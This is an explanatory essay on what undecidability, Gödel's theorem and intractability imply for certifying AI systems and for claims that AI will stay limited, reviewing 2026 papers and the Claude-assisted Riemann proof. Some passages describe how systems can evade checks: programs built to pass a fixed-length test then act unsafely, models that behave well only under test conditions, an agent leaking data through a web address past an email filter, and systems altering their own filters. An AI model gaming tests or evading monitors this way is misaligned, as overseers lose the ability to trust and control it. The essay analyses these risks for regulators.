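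Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, blames the people who deploy software that nobody can examine. He accepts that mathematical limits can make a program impossible to analyse, but designers can avoid those limits, so he regards inscrutability as their choice. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. On this view, a company cannot use undecidability as a defence. The argument is strongest where a checkable design would have done the job. It is weaker for large language models, because nobody knows how to build a checkable system with the same abilities.

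*AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* (Brennan 2023) takes a gloomier view. Brennan asks whether a developer or regulator could have a procedure for determining in advance that an AI system will consistently conform to an ethical norm. The halting problem rules out a procedure that works for all systems and all allowed inputs. Brennan grants that compliance is decidable for some systems on some inputs, and this matters more to a licensing authority than the general result. The authority can license the systems whose developers have demonstrated compliance and refuse the others, so it does not need a procedure that works for every system. Brennan also doubts that liability law can fill the gap. That may be right, but it depends on courts and statutes, and Turing's proof does not help to settle it.

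### Newer theorems about agents and self-modification

Several papers from 2026 extend the argument to AI agents. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to an agent's effects, such as sending messages, changing databases or calling other software. No algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether its effects will comply with a given policy. The result assumes that the agent can run any program and that the policy concerns what programs do, not how they are written.

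McCann advises letting programs issue only structured requests, for instance to send a particular email, and having a single gate check each request before anything happens. This replaces attempts to predict what a program will do. A computer can always determine whether a request carries the required permission. The shop whose payment system refuses large refunds already works this way.

This is good advice, but it leaves much of the work undone, as McCann's own example shows. An agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks only the outgoing emails. The agent looks up confidential records, encodes them in a web address and leaks them by opening the page. McCann's gate would check the browsing request too, but if it only checks whether the agent may browse, the records will still leak. Someone has to write a rule that distinguishes this web address from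 a harmless one. McCann, who uses his employer's system as his working example, acknowledges that the gate will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

McCann also stretches Rice's theorem by applying it to content filters. The theorem concerns what a program does across all its inputs, whereas a filter examines one finished text. Filters do fail, and he explains this better elsewhere in the paper by noting that nobody can formally specify what makes a text harmful.

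In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification. He treats "keeps its safety status when modified" as a non-trivial property of programs and applies Rice's theorem to it. The proof requires a kind of self-modification that makes at least one safe system unsafe. He concedes that exhaustive search can in principle settle the question for a single fixed machine of finite size, but no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines at once.

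A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour keeps changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. Suppose a program outputs the number 2 today, and every night replaces itself with a version that outputs the next even number. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that it will never output an odd number. The theorem rules out a general method for predicting the effects of self-modification. A developer can still restrict a system to changes that provably preserve safety, though this leaves the system fewer ways to improve itself. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small set of permitted changes.

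His practical point about timing is more useful to a regulator. If a system starts running a new version before anyone has checked it, it operates without a valid certificate until the check is done. The remedy is to stop the system after every change and check it again before letting it resume. A law could require this for any certified product that changes after approval, and the argument for such a law doesn't depend on a theorem about all possible machines.

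Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, instead uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan encodes the input, output and policy of a single AI interaction as one string, and proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough number *n*, the system cannot prove that a particular interaction both complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*. If it could, a program shorter than *n* could search through all proofs, find the first one of this kind and print the interaction it is about. The interaction's complexity would then be below *n*, contradicting the proof.

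The impossibility in this proof comes from the statement about complexity. Hasan's corollary drops that statement and claims that no verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity, which his theorem does not support. Suppose the policy requires a car to stay at least fifty metres behind the vehicle ahead. A checker can certify every compliant interaction, whatever its complexity, because it only has to compare the recorded distance with fifty metres and can ignore the rest of the camera data, however random.

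Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This design is reasonable, but the corollary cannot justify it, because if some compliant outputs had no proof that the checker could accept, the AI would have nothing to attach to them.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program, and its owner can usually predict what it will do next.

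### Which rules evidence can confirm

The 2026 paper most useful to people who write rules is *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, by Tomás Pérez-Acle of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has the exact rule, all the code and unlimited time, so a failure can't be blamed on the usual obstacles, such as trade secrets or vague law.

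Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe; it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives; and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper keeps a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden ones. Every entry needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such pair of lists can be complete for any of the three rules.

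| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case the check takes about *T* steps |

Any violation of a prohibition can be verified, but compliance cannot always be proved. If a program opens the safe at step 900, the number 900 is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for 900 steps to confirm the violation. If it runs for a thousand steps without opening the safe, it could still open it on the next one. A mathematical proof can show that a particular program will never open the safe, but no system of proofs can do this for every program that never opens it. Such a system would also identify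 every program that never stops, which Turing's result rules out.

Even violations of the other two rules can be impossible to confirm. When two runs use different secrets, one may publish a report with an extra line, but the other may just be slower and about to publish the same line. A request that has waited a year without an answer may still get one tomorrow.

Pérez-Acle illustrates the problem with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture remains unproved. His program checks the even numbers in order and opens the safe only if it finds an exception, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The code is short and readable. It passed every test of up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program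 built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

But a gatekeeper can refuse the program without waiting for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A developer who wants approval can then remove the instruction that opens the safe. As with containment, the hard part is approving enough of the useful programs.

Any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program will also fail to approve some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program for any given gatekeeper. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe only if it finds one. The gatekeeper cannot have issued that certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the program stays harmless but unapproved. It is about as long as the gatekeeper's checking code plus a fixed addition,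 so the safe programs that a gatekeeper misses need not be astronomically large.

### Time limits and finite machines

A common objection to these results is that real computers are finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must return to an earlier state and will then loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for every real computer.

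This is correct, and anyone who says that Turing's theorem literally applies to a physical machine should concede it. But it is little help to an auditor. Three hundred bits of memory, enough to store about thirty-seven letters, allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) add in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that checking a computer in this way takes a much larger computer, which would in turn take an even larger one to check.

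Pérez-Acle reaches a similar result for time limits. Suppose a rule covers only the first *T* steps of a program. The gatekeeper can then settle every case by running the program for *T* steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. But a programmer can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method finishes early enough for the program to do this within *T* steps, the prediction is wrong. A method that is always right must therefore take close to the full *T* steps on some programs, even if it reads the code instead of running it. By a similar argument, it also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

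Pérez-Acle tested this on eight gatekeepers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time about the program written against them. One ran the program for half the limit, another searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and another tossed a coin.

One of the seven gatekeepers refused every program. It failed because the program written against it did nothing and so deserved approval, but this mistake would have harmed nobody. A gatekeeper that refuses any program it can't verify will sometimes reject a good one, but it won't approve a bad one.

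### Why rarity among random programs is little comfort

Hard cases seldom turn up by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe ones of length 4, but missed 30.2 percent of those of length 24. At that greatest length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. (The counts leave out programs whose status he could not establish.)

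For the confidentiality rule, by contrast, the test wrongly failed up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, however long it ran. In the cases he examined, both runs were publishing the same endless report at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one had published more of it than the other.

The safety figures are useful for screening programs written without the test in mind, but much less useful for programs designed to pass it. A programmer who knows that the test lasts 128 steps can write a short loop that counts to 200 and then opens the safe. That program will pass every time, although a random generator would hardly ever produce it. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and applied the full pollution controls only during the test.

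Selection can also happen without any intention to deceive. If developers train many versions of a model and keep those that pass a safety test, they will keep a version that behaves well only under test conditions as readily as one that always behaves well. A capable system that writes code and has some information about how the checker works could also search for programs that the checker gets wrong. In either case, the programs are no longer a random sample. Pérez-Acle warns that his simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave or how common adversarial programs are.

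A worst-case theorem deserves more weight in AI certification than in, say, testing for random hardware faults. How much more depends on whether the system under test can influence which programs the checker sees and how much it can learn about the checker. Both are facts about a particular deployment that an auditor can investigate and a developer can change.

### Checkers that refuse when in doubt

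Engineers have worked around undecidability for decades, mostly by using sound checkers. A sound checker never approves a bad program, though it may reject or fail to settle some good ones. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes one in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. A technology called eBPF lets users load their own programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash or compromise the whole machine, so every program must first pass a verifier.

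The verifier works in two steps, according to the Linux documentation page *eBPF verifier*. It first checks the program's structure and rejects loops and unreachable instructions. It then simulates every possible path from the first instruction, tracking the kind of value each register holds. If a program adds two memory addresses, for example, the verifier marks the result as no longer a valid address.

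A ban on loops guarantees that programs stop, but it also excludes many useful programs. Later versions of the verifier therefore accept loops with a fixed upper limit, but according to eBPF Docs, the verifier has to check every permutation of the loop. A loop with twenty instructions and a few branches that runs up to 100 times uses up a few thousand instructions of the verifier's complexity limit. If a program exceeds the limit, the programmer has to simplify it, even if it was harmless. Linux users accept this inconvenience because the alternative is to let unchecked code into the kernel.

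The number of good programs a sound checker rejects depends on how sophisticated its analysis is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a very small machine under the crudest safety check, which approves a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. This check approved 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. He also ran more thorough methods on a different collection, all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions. These methods correctly classified 98.2 percent of the programs as safe or unsafe under the safety rule and gave no verdict on the rest. These are toy programs, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for the code that AI agents write.

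He also gives a criterion for when a sound checker is good enough. The checker must approve every program the gatekeeper is obliged to approve and none the gatekeeper is obliged to refuse, and it may approve or refuse any other program. Rule-writers can make this easier by promising approval only to programs in a simple, recognisable form. A law that gave every safe system a right to a certificate would make the task impossible, but licensing laws need not promise that much. An aviation authority, for example, can refuse a new aircraft because the manufacturer has not shown that it is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

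Other systems limit execution instead. On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs submitted by strangers, each step of a transaction uses up gas, which the sender pays for. When the gas runs out, the transaction stops, so nobody has to determine in advance whether a program would run forever. But gas only limits how long a program runs, and a program can steal money in very few steps.

Proof-carrying code requires the supplier of a program to also supply a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding it. The recipient rejects programs without a proof, including infinitely many safe ones. Yampolskiy wants to place the same burden of proof on AI developers, but under proof-carrying code some developers could meet it. To show what can happen without such evidence, Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine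 that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims and used in hospitals. A subtle software bug allowed it to deliver unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths.

### Proving a specification and preventing harm

The most ambitious method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a particular program meets a written specification. Kroll and colleagues call it the most helpful thing a programmer can do where it is feasible, because a proof, unlike a test, covers every case. Engineers have used related techniques in aviation to ensure that guidance software never crashes.

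Melo and colleagues want to apply the same idea to AI by having developers build systems only from operations with proven properties and combine those operations only in ways that preserve the properties. They also propose that an acceptable AI must always halt, meaning it reaches a final state after finitely many steps.

A standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always finishes computing its output. A language model also halts if the length of its output is limited. The halting problem therefore does not prevent anyone from auditing these models, although it can apply if a model is allowed to write and run programs without a time limit.

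The remaining problem is size. If a network takes an input of *L* bits, an auditor could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and check each output. For a message of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, that is about 10<sup>2408</sup> trials. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output of the model. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge has already approved. The combined system therefore returns only outputs the judge accepts, whatever the model inside it does.

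Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite machine does not extend to whatever the machine may turn itself into. This objection is fair for systems that can modify their own filter, but it is weaker if the filter runs on separate hardware that the model cannot change, or if the law requires a new certificate after each modification.

Defining the judge is a bigger difficulty, and Melo and colleagues call it the main practical problem with the filter. A proof that an AI satisfies its judge is only as useful as the judge. A judge that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1 takes one line of code, but nobody can write a comparable program that decides whether medical advice will harm the patient who reads it, or whether a piece of software contains a weakness that someone will exploit next year.

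Specifications can go wrong even for trivial tasks. Desai's example of a correct algorithm is a sorting algorithm that always returns a set of numbers in ascending order. If a programmer specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that discards all the numbers and returns an empty list meets the specification, and a formal proof would confirm it. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Somebody will notice that omission within minutes, but people may disagree about whether a specification of "harm" or "discrimination" is missing anything at all.

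Kroll and colleagues point out that laws are often imprecise on purpose, since legislators may leave a word for courts to interpret later. Software needs a precise rule, so whoever writes the specification has to choose one meaning. That choice is a policy decision, even if an engineer makes it. Undecidability does not cause this problem, so a machine that could solve the halting problem would not remove it.

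### Rules that a program can visibly meet

Pérez-Acle uses his results to advise rule-writers that a requirement can be certified on evidence if the program meets it by doing something observable that later behaviour cannot undo. Examples include publishing a signed attestation before acting and calling an audit function on a given input. A finite record then proves that the program has met the requirement. "Never leak personal data" and "always respond eventually" cannot be certified this way, because no finite record can settle them for every program.

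A small change in wording can make a rule impossible to confirm from a log. An auditor can confirm compliance with "The agent must record a human approval before its first payment" once the log contains an approval followed by the payment. "The agent must record a human approval before every payment" is effectively a prohibition, because the agent must never pay without approval. An auditor cannot confirm from a log of past payments that the agent will obey this rule tomorrow, but the bank can still enforce it by refusing any payment that arrives without an approval.

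For requirements that do not fit the confirmable form, Pérez-Acle offers rule-writers two alternatives. They can use a sound checker and accept that it will reject some good programs, or they can enforce the rule while the program runs and accept the burden of supervising it. A statute on AI agents could combine all three approaches by requiring developers to file a signed safety assessment before release, admitting only agents that run inside an approved sandbox, and requiring banks and cloud providers to block specified actions when an agent attempts them.

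The weakness of the confirmable form is that someone can perform the required act without preventing harm. A company can file a signed assessment for a dangerous product, and a human can approve every payment without reading any of them. Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm, and this is also true of any required event. A visible act is worth requiring if it makes harm less likely or leaves evidence that a court can use. Whether a particular act does either is an empirical question that regulators would have to keep checking after the rule takes effect.

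## Incompleteness and intractability as arguments that AI will stay limited

Some writers use impossibility theorems to reassure people about AI. They reason that if mathematics limits what any program can do, AI will never match the human mind, and a law about superintelligence would regulate something that will never exist. One version of the argument is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Another is based on problems that a computer could solve in principle, but only by running for longer than the universe has existed.

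### What Gödel's theorem requires

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936, applies to every formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a sentence and its negation), has axioms that a program can list, and can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. For every such system, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

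Gödel's original 1931 proof encoded a formal system's sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence about numbers could also describe proofs. He constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system did prove G, it could confirm by a finite calculation that the proof exists, and so would also prove the negation of G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that the system cannot disprove G, but Rosser found a way to avoid it. Gödel's second theorem states that no such consistent system can prove its own consistency.

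The theorem depends on all three conditions. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G. A system that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would be complete, but no program could list its axioms. Alfred Tarski found a complete set of axioms for elementary geometry, which cannot express enough about whole numbers for Gödel's construction to work.

Harper (2026), in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, explains the proof of Gödel's theorem clearly but states the theorem for any rules powerful enough to handle basic arithmetic, which omits the first two conditions. He considers it relevant to the AI boom because all software consists of rules. A chatbot does run on rules, since a computer adds and multiplies numbers as a program directs, but it doesn't derive its sentences from axioms. It also sometimes contradicts itself, and the theorem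 doesn't apply to a collection of sentences that contains contradictions.

The logician Torkel Franzén wrote a book about such misreadings, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), with examples from theology to physics. He points out that the theorem guarantees a gap only in what a system can prove about arithmetic. Even if an AI reasoned strictly from axioms, the theorem would be no reason to expect it to fail at designing a drug or breaking into a bank.

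### Whether people can see what machines cannot

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose some program produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish. This program corresponds to a formal system, F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician does not accept contradictions.
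3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that this sentence is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the first premise. No program can therefore match the mathematician.

Premise 4 is the weak one. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and, as Franzén stresses, F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F would be a complete description of one person's mathematical reasoning. Nobody has written one, and anyone who had one would still have to find out whether it contained a contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, summarise the standard objection that people can't be certain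 their own reasoning is sound, which they trace back to Turing.

History supports this objection. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built his life's work on axioms he took to be true. In 1902, Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that they led to a contradiction.

People have Gödel sentences of a sort, too. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested a sentence which states that Lucas cannot consistently assert that very sentence. If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. The sentence is therefore true, and anyone except Lucas can consistently assert it.

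Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, little would follow for governance. For every machine, there would be a statement of arithmetic that a person could establish and the machine could not, but the machine could still be better than people at everything that worries a regulator.

### Popular claims and the mathematics of 2026

Popular articles tend to skip the argument about Gödel sentences. The 2021 Mind Matters article claimed that much of human thought is not computable and gave common sense as an example. It said that computers succeed at chess because in chess "the map is the territory", and that real life is hardly like that. Turing proved that some functions are not computable, but neither he nor the article showed that common sense is one of them.

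A September 2026 InternetUA article relays a piece from the science site Futura about why AI "will never surpass us". Its conclusion, that more computing power yields faster tools but not an all-knowing mind, is much weaker than that claim.

Ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below *N* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *N*. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

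The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted how the hypothesis is stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

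Two of the checkers used in that verification come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but this guarantee holds only "relative to set theory". Gödel's second theorem implies that any such guarantee must rest on assumptions that cannot be justified within the system. Mathematicians have worked under this condition since 1931, and it gave nobody a reason to doubt the verified result.

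Claude is a program, so every theorem about programs applies to it, yet Claude and Alpöge, who guided it, found a proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. This refutes the inference that a limit on all programs puts a ceiling on AI at or below the human level, though it doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, whose argument concerns sentences that a given system cannot prove. In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve another open problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By the end of October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was writing on his blog, in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), of AI "solving more and more major open math problems".

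Landgrebe and Smith (2026) made a more scholarly case for permanent limits in the same autumn. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. It dismisses high scores on AI tests, partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. That is a reasonable worry about tests, but leakage could not explain a first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since the training data could not have contained one.

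Their main claim is about open-ended environments, not mathematics, which has fixed rules. Its weak point is the idea that intelligent behaviour requires a model of the whole environment. A pilot can land in turbulence without predicting the path of every gust. People manage in a complex world with very incomplete models of it, and showing that machines cannot do the same would require a separate proof.

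Policymakers who accepted such arguments would have underestimated what was coming. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports reactions to the Riemann proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The proof is better evidence about what AI can do than a theorem from 1936, though it does not show that either of them is right about control.

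### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan, of Google Research and the University of Southern California, formalize the comparison between people and machines. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, but they define these terms quite differently from how a buyer or regulator usually would.

| Word | Definition in the theorem | Usual meaning |
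|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Never gives a wrong answer, but may decline to answer | Wrong rarely enough for the purpose |
| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate | People have good reason to rely on it |
| Human-level reasoning | Has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve | Does most tasks about as well as a capable person |

The proof is a variant of Turing's argument in which the checker may also answer "don't know". Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on its own code. If A answers that the program always stops, the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, the program stops at once. An accurate A can therefore never answer that the program always stops, because that would make the answer false, and so the program does always stop. People who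 trust A to be accurate can work this out, but A has to answer "don't know".

The full proof covers systems that use randomness or that never finish. It also extends to planning, to searching a network for a route, and to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. A retrained version of A could learn the answer for the old program, but someone could then write the same kind of program about the new version.

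The proof relies on the word "trusted", which means that the people in it assume A is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that the program stops if A is accurate, and A could prove this too. If their trust is misplaced, their conclusion may be false. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could reach the same conclusion just as easily, so the advantage belongs to any human or AI system judging A from outside.

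"Human-level" is just as demanding, because it covers every problem, including problems about the system itself. No person would meet this standard. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", she is wrong, because she has just answered "no". If she says "yes", she is wrong, because she hasn't. Being careful, she stays silent. A friend who knows her well can correctly predict that she won't answer "no", so by the theorem's standard, Alice would fall short of human-level reasoning.

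An earlier version of the paper called the same properties "safety" and "general intelligence". The newer terms are better because "no AI can be safe, trusted and general" sounds like grounds for a ban. But the theorem shows that a system that never makes a mistake must decline to answer certain questions about itself, which a regulator should welcome.

Panigrahy and Sharan show that the limit still holds for systems that only have to estimate the probability that a program stops to within 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes running, they construct a program that provably stops at least 99 percent of the time, but about which the system always declines to answer. The limit no longer applies if the system may make occasional mistakes. A hospital would still want a system that misjudged one self-referring program and was right about everything else, even though it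 would not count as accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that self-reference may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems. An AI agent that reviews software may well come across code that calls the same agent, and it should say so when it can't determine what that code does.

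### Intractable problems and the travelling salesman

Some problems have a correct method but no fast one. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, and intractable otherwise. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in about ten millionths of a second. A method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take the same computer some 40 trillion years.

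The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can also solve quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem therefore has no fast general method unless P equals NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

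A Russian-language story on a Ukrainian news site confuses this kind of hardness with the slowness of one method, checking every possible route. *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically", October 2026) discusses the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It reports that thirty cities can be visited in more than 260 nonillion orders (about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup>), and that the fastest modern computer would need 8.4 quadrillion years to try them all. It concludes that no increase in processor speed could solve the problem.

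This number is too high even as a count of routes. A round trip can start in any city and run in either direction, so each route appears sixty times in the total. The times also imply a computer that checks a billion routes a second, which is far slower than the fastest machines. But the serious mistake is to assume that a computer has to try every order.

Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method in 1962. Once the salesman has visited a set of cities and is in one of them, the best way to finish the trip doesn't depend on the order in which he visited the others. So the computer only needs to store the shortest path for each set of cities and each final city. Thirty cities form about a billion sets. Each set has up to thirty possible final cities, and each final city has up to thirty possible cities before it, so the method takes roughly 10<sup>12</sup> steps.

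| Cities | Trying every order | Quantum search through every order | Held–Karp method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77 years | 2 seconds | Less than half a second |
| 30 | 8.4 quadrillion years | 6 months | About 16 minutes |

The first two columns of times come from the story, and the last assumes the same billion steps a second. For thirty cities, an ordinary computer running the Held–Karp method from 1962 would be about 16,000 times as fast as the story's hypothetical quantum computer. That method also slows down quickly, taking about three weeks for forty cities. The problem is NP-hard, but the number of possible routes doesn't show that. A pack of cards has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>, and a child can sort the pack in a few minutes. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes for the salesman through tens of thousands of points by exploiting the structure of the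 particular map.

Professionals can make a related mistake. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) criticise a journal article that claimed to prove that P and NP are different. They object that the article makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A proof that a problem is hard must rule out every method, including those nobody has invented.

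The news story attributes its findings to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no author or title. Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953, and the story cites the theorem, with that date, as the second of its two barriers to safe AI. The study is therefore almost certainly Rice's paper, which does not discuss the travelling salesman problem or AI.

The story's link to AI safety is even weaker. To show that safety checks need colossal computing power, it uses the example of six safety settings with ten options each, which give a million combinations. A computer running a billion checks a second would test them all in a thousandth of a second.

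### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more careful argument from intractability in the journal article *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that it is false to claim general AI is inevitable.

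Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free, unbiased samples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program below a given length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed with modest probability. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable.

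The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the examples, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out unless fast methods exist for everything in NP. With the same exception, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

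Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The informal problem is about data on human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to work on any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources scramble their labels with a cryptographic function, so that nobody can learn the pattern. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is such a source.

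Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, which they learned to do years ago. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person playing chess almost always makes legal moves, and a person writing English mostly follows its grammar. A learning method can be built to exploit this structure, just as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet exploit the structure of natural images. The theorem doesn't establish whether human behaviour has enough structure to make learning feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it does.

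The result has two possible defences. The first is that the engineer's ideal conditions make her task easier than any real one, so the theorem gives a minimum level of difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in some respects but harder in another, by requiring success on every source of data. The second is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour must include unlearnable patterns. He replies that people need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and their notes would make the pattern easier to learn. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this failure is not evidence of anything interesting about human intelligence.

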